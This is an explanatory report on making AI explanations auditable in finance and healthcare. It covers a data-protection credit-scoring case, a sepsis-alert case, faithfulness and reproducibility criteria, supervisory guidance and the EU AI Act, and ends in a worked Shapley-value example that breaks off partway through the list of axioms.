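# Interpretability Tools in Healthcare and Finance When Explanations Must Be Auditable

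## Explanations of AI decisions, and what an audit demands of them

Banks and insurers use statistical and machine-learning models to decide who gets credit or cover, and at what price. Hospitals use them to flag patients at risk and to read scans. An explanation is a statement for a given audience of why a model gave an output or how it behaves in general. Researchers built many explanation tools to debug their own models or learn from them. Because of data protection law, consumer credit law and financial supervision, an explanation can now also become evidence, and someone outside the team that built the model may check it months or years after the decision. An explanation is auditable if this outsider can trace it, recompute it and test it against the model that produced the decision.

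### A refused phone contract and a sepsis alert

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment on EU data protection law, concerns a customer known as CK. A mobile operator in Austria refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. The firm challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had sent CK a score and the remark that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting", and the judges held that this did not let her understand how the score came about. The firm then added nothing, Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling, and CK sued again. The second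 court noticed that the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite.

*Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a clinical case involving Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. She received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, though this could expose him to infection and add to his costs.

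People in several different positions may come back to decisions like these and ask why, and the same answer will not satisfy them all.

A person affected by an AI decision wants to know whether to contest it and what would have changed it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, September 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, suggests that a lay customer may get more from one concrete sentence, such as "your mortgage would have been approved with 15% less debt", than from a technical account.

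A professional user such as Beebe has to act on the output, and needs to know whether the calculation included the fact that worries her. Her doubt was reasonable, since most sepsis alerts are false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined version 2 of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a vendor of hospital record systems. At one threshold, only 14.5% of alerts were right when counted by hospital stay. Counted by individual prediction, there were roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

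An internal validator works for the bank or hospital but not for the team that built the model. The validator checks whether the model's reasons make sense across thousands of cases, ideally before the institution uses it on any customer or patient. A regulator checks whether the institution complies with the law and can order it to disclose more, as the Austrian authority did. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that a financial supervisor is unlikely to trust a model whose results nobody can understand.

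A court may have to settle whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the firm would have to hand over at a minimum:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

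The expert also wanted the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after CK's score, so she could verify the rest.

### Four kinds of model

How hard it is to satisfy such a list depends on the model.

A scorecard assigns points to each band of each input, such as a range of income or of years at an address, then adds the points and compares the total with a cut-off. Anyone with the table of points can recompute a score by hand. The Vienna expert's list resembles the specification of a scorecard.

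A gradient-boosted model is a large set of small decision trees, each a short sequence of if-then questions. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model sums their outputs. A person can follow one tree but can hardly follow the sum of several hundred, where the same input may raise the score in some trees and lower it in others.

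An image network passes the pixels of a scan or photograph through many layers of simple arithmetic to compute an output such as the probability of a tumour. Unlike a named input such as "income", a pixel is not something a clinician could cite as a reason, so an explanation is usually a map that highlights parts of the picture.

A language model uses billions of internal parameters to continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually picks each token at random from among the most likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. The model can also write out reasons for its answer, but it generates those reasons the same way, so they are not a record of the computation that produced the answer.

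### Explainability, interpretability and two further distinctions

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish explainability from interpretability, terms that many writers use interchangeably. Explainability is how far somebody can explain to a person why a model produced a given output. Interpretability is how far a person can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at that output. An interpretable model is therefore explainable, but the reverse need not hold. Both are matters of degree, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent".

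The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nearly reverses the two terms. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's voluntary risk framework, explainability refers to the mechanisms of a system ("how"), and interpretability refers to the meaning of its output to the user ("why"). NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change. A hospital that promises its regulator "interpretable" outputs has promised to explain what the outputs mean under NIST's definition, but how the system works under the Financial Stability Institute's. This report follows the Financial Stability Institute's usage from here on.

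A *local* explanation concerns one output, such as CK's refusal. A *global* explanation concerns the model's general behaviour, such as which inputs move scores most across all applicants. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues assign local explanations mainly to customers and global ones to developers, validators and regulators. The Vienna case blurs that division, because the expert wanted other people's scores to verify one person's.

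Explanations also differ in where they come from. A readable model, such as a scorecard or a small decision tree, is simple enough that its structure serves as the explanation. For other models, developers run a separate procedure, called a post hoc method, on the finished model. One such method, feature attribution, divides an output among the inputs, often using Shapley values, which come from game theory. Another, counterfactual explanation, identifies a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. With a post hoc method, the auditor has to examine both the model and the procedure that explains it, which has its own settings, versions and possible bugs.

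### Six criteria for an auditable explanation

The criteria below are this reference's synthesis and have no legal force as a set. Two of them closely resemble criteria in a NIST draft on explainable AI. According to Wiley Connect's *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a law firm's summary, the draft asks that explanations be meaningful to their users and correctly reflect the system's process.

| Criterion | What it requires | An example of failure |
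|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The explanation matches what the model computed. | A sepsis tool cites a rising temperature, but the alert came from a doctor's order for a blood culture. |
| Stable | Near-identical cases, or slightly different settings, give much the same explanation. | Two applicants whose incomes differ by €1 receive different main reasons. |
| Reproducible | The same procedure, run again, gives the same explanation. | A validator reruns a language model's credit memo and gets new reasons for the same applicant. |
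| Traceable | The explanation leads back to one model version and one input record. | A hospital updates its model in March and cannot tell which version raised an alert in February. |
| Checkable | A party independent of the provider has enough access to test it. | A lender pleads trade secrecy and shows its formula to nobody. |
| Intelligible | The intended audience can understand and use it. | A refused customer receives the scoring formula. |

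Faithfulness matters most because an explanation can meet the other five criteria and still be untrue. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Unfaithful explanations can look sensible. An earlier version of the Epic sepsis model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model had picked up on the clinicians' own suspicion. If a screen had listed only vital signs as the model's reasons, the explanation would have made medical sense to a nurse and misled her. *Leveraging generative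 AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that plausible but unfaithful explanations invite overtrust where the stakes are highest, and that more critical decisions need stricter verification.

Researchers have not agreed on a single test of faithfulness. Two common tests use the inputs that an explanation identifies as important. The sufficiency test keeps only those inputs and checks whether the model's score stays about the same, while the comprehensiveness test deletes them and checks whether the score falls. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. A lender's claim that its explanations are faithful therefore means little unless the lender names the test it used and justifies that choice.

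Traceability is easier to achieve than faithfulness and is readily mistaken for it. The job-interview system in *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) cites passages from the candidate's answers, and a fixed procedure confirms that each passage occurs there. Only six of 648 assessments were marked unverifiable or as mere context. Yet the check reduced disagreements with the reference ratings only from nine to eight, since a genuine quotation can be irrelevant or too thin to support the rating. A similar problem occurs in medicine. In the clinical-trial matching that *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) examines, language models often reached the right decision on a patient's eligibility while their rationales left out relevant conditions or misstated the reasoning. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), another hiring audit, tests whether a model's stated reasons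 agree with the résumé and does not claim that they represent the internal computation.

Reproducing a decision requires stored records. For a credit workflow built on language models, *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) lists the applicant's data, the exact policy versions and the responses that the provider's servers returned at the time. A bank can keep its own inputs and outputs, but it cannot make an outside provider keep an old model running, so even a diligent bank may be able to document a decision but not reproduce it.

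A model that predicts well can still have unstable explanations. The audit protocol in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) grew out of work on models that predict food crises in Madagascar. These models had near-perfect scores on a standard measure of predictive quality, but nearly identical inputs often received different explanations, and the ranking of the important features changed with the explanation tool.

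An explanation that is easy to understand can be hard to check, as CK's case shows. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise, plain explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have altered the result. But the expert's list of what a checker needs included the formula. The judgment partly addresses this conflict by sending material that a firm regards as secret to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. In practice, an institution needs to draw two accounts from one record, a short one for the customer and a full one for whoever verifies it. An auditor should compare the two accounts with each other and with the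 model.

### Forming a hypothesis and judging a claim

Researchers and developers use explanations to form hypotheses. A developer who sees that a wrong prediction relied on an irrelevant input can retrain the model without that input and check whether the error goes away. If the explanation was misleading, she has lost some time. An auditor starts from a claim someone else has made, such as "we refused this applicant because of her payment history", and has to accept or reject it. The party that supplied the explanation often has an interest in the auditor's decision.

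Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) base their argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* on this difference in interests. They call a setting cooperative when the people who give and receive an explanation want the same thing, as in debugging or science, and adversarial when they do not, as when an applicant contests a loan refusal. They count medical diagnosis as cooperative "to a degree". Beebe's position supports that qualification, because Beebe and the hospital both wanted the patient to get well, but only Beebe risked discipline for overriding the alert.

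Their experiments show how much freedom a provider has in choosing an explanation. They ran four explanation methods on one person's prediction from one gradient-boosted model, and the methods disagreed markedly about which of the twelve inputs had mattered. In a toy example with two population groups, changing the reference (the set of cases an attribution method compares the person with) moved almost all the attribution from one input to the other. On a standard German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. A researcher can treat the disagreement as information about the model, but for an auditor it means that a lender who picks the method after seeing the results can also pick the reasons, without stating anything false. An auditor can limit that freedom by requiring the lender to fix the method, reference and settings in advance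 and record them.

Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision. They say an examiner who can query the model should ignore the supplied explanations and test its decisions directly, for instance for unequal treatment of groups. This is good advice for a regulator who suspects discrimination, but it does not help CK, who has a right to an explanation of her own refusal. An auditor can reject a false reason without first finding a unique true one. The Vienna court, for example, could see that very good credit standing does not explain a refusal.

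## What financial supervisors and the EU AI Act ask institutions to show

CK won her explanation under data protection law, which gives rights to individuals. Financial supervisors instead ask whether a bank or insurer understands its models well enough to catch a bad one, and an explanation is one kind of evidence for that. Supervisors in the US, the UK, Canada and Singapore ask for this evidence mostly through guidance, which leaves both them and the institutions considerable discretion. The EU has also set duties for high-risk AI systems in a statute, the AI Act, with fines for violations.

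### The US letter SR 26-2

For fifteen years, the main US text on model risk management was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Model risk management covers a bank's procedures for developing, validating, monitoring and documenting its models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same text.

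The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A statistical scorecard and a gradient-boosted credit model both meet that definition, but a fixed rule such as "refuse applicants under 18" does not. Validation is the assessment of whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie. It has three components.

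To judge whether a model's design is conceptually sound, validators assess and document the main modelling choices, the assumptions, the selection of data and the tests that developers ran. If the model rests on a theory, they can examine that too. For instance, a scorecard that rewards applicants for missed payments contradicts what lenders know about default. A model built from several hundred decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it, has no such theory. For models like these, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical.

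Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, for example the predicted default rate with the actual one. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change.

SR 26-2 addresses explanations through the phrase "interpretability measures". The agencies do not define the phrase, name a method or say how good a measure has to be, and they present such measures as one option among several. A bank could compare its boosted model with a simpler one, find similar predictions, and call the design sound without having explained any decision. An examiner might object, but she would be relying on the letter's general principle that validators should weigh the quality of the evidence.

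Earlier US guidance was more explicit about explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing before the new guidance, cite the OCC's 2021 handbook on model risk. When a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the handbook called for determining whether its level of explainability suited its use. It also called for examiners to assess whether a bank's risk ratings took explainability into account. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that sent the new guidance to national banks, rescinded that handbook and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

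The new letter also has less force. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate departure, because examiners had long treated the 2011 letter as if it were law. A footnote still lets supervisors act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds a credit model that nobody at the bank can explain therefore has to argue that this lack of understanding is an unsafe or unsound practice.

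That argument may now be harder to win. Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* (2026) describes a final rule of 27 August in which the OCC and the FDIC reorganised supervisory standards around material financial risk. Giving refused applicants the wrong reasons can harm them a great deal and the bank very little, so consumer law may address such errors better than bank supervision.

The agencies expect the letter to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It can also be relevant to smaller banks that have many models, complex models, or business outside traditional community banking. A bank should match its effort to each model's materiality, which combines how much business depends on the model with how important its purpose is. A model the bank judges immaterial may need little more than an entry in a list and some monitoring. Material models warrant what the agencies call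 effective challenge, meaning criticism from experts independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force a change.

### What the generative AI exclusion leaves to each bank

Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the letter because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI, such as a language model, produces text or other content. Agentic AI takes actions, such as starting a payment, with limited supervision. According to the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the letter leaves out.

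SR 26-2 can cover only part of the process behind a decision. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and enters her monthly income in a form, and a scorecard turns the form into a score. SR 26-2 covers the scorecard but not the language model. The bank has to decide whether the language model belongs in its model inventory, who tests the income figures, how often, and what error rate is acceptable. If the language model misread a statement, the scorecard's explanation ("income too low") would correctly describe how the scorecard worked but still give the applicant a false reason.

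The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) predicts that examiners will ask about such systems anyway, on safety and soundness grounds. It also notes that the 2011 letter assumed individual models, each with an owner, a validator and performance thresholds, whereas agents work in networks where one agent's output becomes another's input. A bank may therefore have a validated explanation for every step but nobody who can account for the result.

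The agencies saw explainability as an open problem. A 2026 OCC risk report, quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), lists "lack of explainability" among the governance challenges of advanced AI, along with validation methods that the industry is still developing. In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI.

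Banks can use the US Treasury's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework as a template. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) reports that the Treasury issued it in February. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), it contains 230 control objectives, developed with more than 100 financial institutions, and many of the objectives specify the evidence a bank should be able to produce in an audit. The framework predates SR 26-2, so it was not written to fill this gap, but it is far more specific than the letter.

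On 4 November 2026 the OCC returned to the excluded systems in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the term federal agencies now use for artificial intelligence, following an executive order that autumn. Under the framework, a risk rating may depend more on the consequences of failure, the authority a bank has given the system and the degree of human oversight than on technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start transactions may therefore pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

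Explainability is one factor in that rating. According to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), examiners consider whether someone can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal duties, such as the notice a US lender must send to a refused applicant. This test is more useful to a validator than "interpretability measures" because it identifies the duties the explanation must meet. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

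The OCC also doubts that validating these systems once before launch is enough. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that outputs can differ from run to run, and that a vendor's update or a new prompt can change a system's behaviour. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) adds that banks should consider keeping records that would let them reconstruct significant AI actions.

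None of this creates a duty, and Steptoe notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) observes that most of the text describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. A national bank can now see which questions its examiner is likely to ask, but not which answers the examiner will accept. Its existing legal duties still apply, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) highlights the OCC's warning that an opaque system can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach.

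State-chartered banks answer to a state supervisor as well as a federal one. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the association of those state officials, published an AI framework in September 2026. Steptoe describes it as a risk-based approach for state examiners and groups it with the federal texts, which generally rely on existing principles and add no AI-specific requirements.

Supervisors had begun asking banks about AI agents before the OCC published its framework. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), an October Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, cites unnamed people who said that the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks whether they could clearly track and audit the agents' decisions. The three agencies declined to comment.

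### The case for trading some explainability for performance

The Financial Stability Institute paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, which supplied this report's definitions, also makes a policy argument. The US documents it lists, the 2011 letter and the 2021 handbook, have since been withdrawn, but the argument does not depend on them.

Only a couple of the reviewed guidance documents on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US mention explainability. It is implicit in the rest, because a board has to understand a model to challenge it, developers have to be able to state its logic to document it, and an independent validator needs a description of its design to judge it.

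Such provisions, if read strictly, would rule out deep neural networks, because nobody can conclusively attribute their outputs to particular combinations of inputs. A model that lacks explainability and serves a critical purpose will also probably get a high risk rating, so the same provisions will apply to it more strictly even though it is less able to meet them.

A supervisor could respond by requiring a post hoc method for every complex model, for example SHAP, a family of feature attribution methods based on Shapley values. But these methods have weaknesses of their own, and the paper lists five:

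- The explanation may be wrong about what produced the decision.
- A slight change in the input can produce a very different explanation.
- An explanation that holds for the cases at hand may fail for a larger population.
- Nobody has an agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, so there is nothing to mark it against.
- A false explanation can sound convincing.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that one explanation method may not be enough for a complex model and that supervisors may need to require several. Bordt and colleagues found that different methods can disagree. When they do, the bank has to justify the one it relies on.

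The main proposal is to let institutions trade some explainability for performance. Developers would first have to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones across a variety of scenarios. If it is "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could allow it even though it misses the explainability standard, provided that the shortfall is limited and the supervisor has considered how risky the use is. In return, the institution might have to monitor outputs continuously and test frequently whether results are stable and repeatable, with outside parties doing some of the testing. It might also need stronger data governance, more human oversight, and circuit breakers that halt the model automatically in extreme situations.

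The proposal is tighter for models that set a bank's regulatory capital, which the bank must hold to absorb losses. Supervisors might allow complex models only for certain risk categories and exposures. They might also apply a stricter output floor, a minimum for the capital figure the model can produce.

Supporters can point out that a ban also does harm. A lender that must use a weaker model will refuse some people who would have repaid and lend to others who then default. The proposal also requires the bank to justify its model against a simpler alternative, which a general demand for "explainability" does not.

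Complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones, according to a 2023 report by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge. Where the gain is small, a bank has little reason to give up interpretability. The requirement to compare models would reveal these cases, as long as the bank puts as much work into the simple model as into the one it wants to use.

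The safeguards also suit some audiences better than others. A supervisor can use repeatability tests and output monitoring to check whether a model behaves consistently, but a consistent model can still refuse people for a bad reason. A bank may also wait years to learn which mortgages default, and it rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A waiver from a bank supervisor might therefore be reasonable for a fraud filter, where feedback comes quickly, but much less so for a lending model whose customers have a legal right to reasons.

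### Model guidance in the UK, Canada and Singapore

Most financial authorities have not written separate rules for AI. Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, a Financial Stability Institute paper, cite a survey of 49 jurisdictions in which most respondents planned no new AI regulation in finance in the near future. They suggest this is because existing financial rules already address the risks and supervisors prefer rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses.

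The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its model risk principles in May 2023 and has applied them since May 2024 to banks with permission to use internal models for regulatory capital. The principles count lack of explainability toward a model's complexity, which raises its risk tier and the scrutiny it gets. The PRA also expects a bank to understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to its users, but it does not prescribe a technique. A UK validator has a firmer basis than a US one for objecting to an unexplained model because the PRA's principles explicitly address explainability.

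Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guideline E-23 from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) when it was still a draft, after the consultation had closed in March 2024. In that draft, OSFI expected validation to ensure that the relevant stakeholders could understand the model, the most direct expectation of this kind in their comparison. OSFI published the final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers AI and machine-learning models and applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks.

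The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) pays more attention to customers. Under its principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, firms that use AI should give people ways to ask about decisions that affect them, appeal them and request a review. In 2024, MAS noted a general lack of established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI. In November 2025, it proposed broader guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions.

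Supervisors differ most over models that banks buy from third parties. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that validators may have to work from the best available information. In SR 26-2, the US agencies acknowledge that a bank may never see a vendor's code, data or methodology, but still describe validating the product as an important part of managing the risk. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates is the strictest of these supervisors, and says a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model.

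In many countries, capital models must also meet detailed requirements set by the international Basel standards. Dutch supervisors have pointed out that AI may struggle with the requirement that results be "plausible and intuitive", since a model can be counterintuitive and still estimate credit exposure better than a traditional one. An auditor who rejects every surprising explanation will therefore sometimes reject a correct one.

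### Insurance supervisors

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets global standards for the sector, issued a paper on AI in July 2025 that covers explanations in more detail than SR 26-2 does. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, the paper calls on supervisors to require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially where these affect consumers or solvency or serve a legal requirement. It singles out claims decisions and disputes.

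The association offers several ways to comply. An insurer could deploy only simple systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine its traditional models. It could also pair a complex system with an explanation tool, as long as it recognises the tool's limits. Where the risk is high or the tool is weak, it should consider a simpler model. If it cannot achieve the desired level of explanation, it should consider documenting other safeguards, including human oversight. Explanations should also fit the audience, with more technical information for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders.

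In the US, states regulate insurance, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which about half of the states have since issued in some form. The bulletin calls for a written AI programme and lists what examiners may request, including assessments of the interpretability, reproducibility and traceability of predictive models. In 2026 a group of states piloted an evaluation tool, a set of standard questionnaires that examiners can use under their existing powers. The questionnaires cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, which systems are high-risk and what data those systems draw on.

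Colorado has gone beyond guidance with a 2021 statute that prohibits insurers from using external consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. Regulations under the statute require insurers in the covered lines of insurance to document how they govern these systems.

### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, but not detecting financial fraud. Many medical devices that contain AI also qualify through the EU's product safety rules. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider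 and deployer.

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. An annex sets the minimum content, which includes the system's general logic, the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system optimises for, the training data, and the testing. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs. A bank's validator would want to see much of the same material when assessing conceptual soundness.

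Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor how the systems operate. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, and leaves providers of credit or medical systems to work out which events matter.

Article 13 comes closest to a duty to explain. The provider must design the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions for use that cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The words "where applicable" leave room for dispute. A provider could say that its model has no explanation function to describe. A supervisor could answer that the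 design falls short because a lender cannot interpret a bare score.

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. For Melissa Beebe, the nurse with the doubtful sepsis alert, such a design would have been only part of the solution, because the ability to override an alert helps little if hospital rules require a physician's approval to do so. The Act partly addresses this by separately requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

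Articles 11 to 14 serve deployers and authorities. The affected person's own right to an explanation is in Article 86.

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and a year later for AI in regulated products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the law entered into force on 27 July and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include credit scoring and insurance, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Once the duties apply, a breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

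The Act sets goals and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. It specifies no explanation method, test of faithfulness or threshold for "sufficiently transparent". The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting harmonised standards, and their slow progress was a main reason for the delay. Following a standard will be voluntary, but once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that complies with it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The wording of those standards may therefore matter more to an auditor than that of Article 13.

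The EU AI Act lets financial institutions keep the technical documentation it requires with the records they already maintain under financial services law. It also generally makes national financial supervisors responsible for enforcing the Act against these institutions. The same supervisor could therefore use one validation file to assess both an institution's risk management and its compliance with the Act.

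### Who asks for what

| Source of the demand | Who must answer | What they should be able to show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding law** | | | |
| EU AI Act, Articles 11–14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation, automatic logs, outputs that deployers can interpret, a design that allows human oversight | Applies from 2 December 2027 (credit scoring, life and health insurance) or 2 August 2028 (AI in regulated products) |
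| EU data protection law | Firms that make automated decisions about people | A plain account of the procedure and principles applied to the person's data | In force |
| US consumer credit law | Lenders | The reasons for refusing credit or worsening its terms | In force |
| Colorado insurance law | Insurers in the lines covered | How they govern algorithms and external consumer data | In force |
| **Guidance** | | | |
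| SR 26-2 (US) | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring; interpretability measures are optional | Not enforceable; excludes generative and agentic AI |
| OCC framework (US) | National banks, through their examiners | For generative and agentic AI, a rationale sufficient for the legal duties that apply | Creates no new expectations |
| State bank supervisors' framework (US) | Institutions under state supervision | How they manage the risks of their AI activities | For examiners |
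| PRA principles (UK) | Banks with approved internal capital models | Merits and limits of each model; a risk tier that reflects poor explainability | Supervisory expectation |
| OSFI guideline E-23 (Canada) | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Management of model risk, including AI models | Takes effect 1 May 2027 |
| MAS principles (Singapore) | Financial firms that use AI | Channels for inquiry, appeal and review | Guidance |
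| NAIC model bulletin (US states) | Insurers in states that adopted it | A written AI programme; assessments of interpretability and traceability | Guidance |
| International insurance supervisors' paper | Insurers, through national supervisors | Meaningful explanations fitted to the audience, or documented safeguards | Guidance for supervisors |

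## How an explanation is computed: feature attributions, counterfactuals and readable models

Few of these rules name a method for computing an explanation. The international insurance supervisors come closest with a paper that, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, mentions Shapley values and LIME as examples. Both depend on settings that an analyst chooses. A readable model avoids most of those settings but may be less accurate.

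### Dividing a score among three facts

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a risk score 60 points above that of a reference applicant, who uses little of her card limit, has never missed a payment and has a long credit history. The applicant differs only in having high card utilisation (U), missed payments (M) and a short history (H). To measure the effect of any combination of these differences, an analyst applies only that combination to the reference applicant and runs the model again.

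| Facts changed | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| U | 10 |
| M | 20 |
| H | 5 |
| U and M | 50 |
| U and H | 15 |
| M and H | 25 |
| U, M and H | 60 |

The three separate effects add up to only 35 points. Most of the other 25 come from the combination of high utilisation and missed payments, which raises the score by 50 points, not the 30 their separate effects add up to. The analyst could introduce the facts one at a time and credit each with the rise it causes, but the result would depend on the order. Utilisation would be credited with 10 points if introduced first and 30 if introduced just after missed payments.

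The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the same problem in 1953 for players who divide a joint payoff. His solution is to average over every possible order. Three facts have six orders:

| Order of entry | Credit to U | Credit to M | Credit to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, M, H | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| U, H, M | 10 | 45 | 5 |
| M, U, H | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| M, H, U | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| H, U, M | 10 | 45 | 5 |
| H, M, U | 35 | 20 | 5 |
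| **Average** | **21.7** | **31.7** | **6.7** |

The unrounded shares (130/6, 190/6 and 40/6) sum to exactly 60. In general, with d facts in the full set N, and with v(S) as the rise in score when the analyst changes the facts in S, the share of fact i is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The final bracket is the extra rise from adding i once the facts in S are in place. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those facts come before i. For utilisation, the sum is 10/3 + 30/6 + 10/6 + 35/3, or 21.7.

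### What the axioms give an auditor

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four axioms, each of which has a practical use in an audit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) presents the axioms and the proof.

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the whole gap. An auditor can add up a lender's attributions and look for a shortfall, which would point to a bug, an approximation or an omitted input. A correct total does not prove the split, since 20, 20 and 20 also make 60.
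- **Symmetry.** Two facts with the same effect in every combination get the same share. A lender cannot shift credit to whichever fact would look better in a letter.
- **Dummy.** A fact that never changes v gets zero. If an input that the model ignores has a share, the auditor should ask how the analyst built v.
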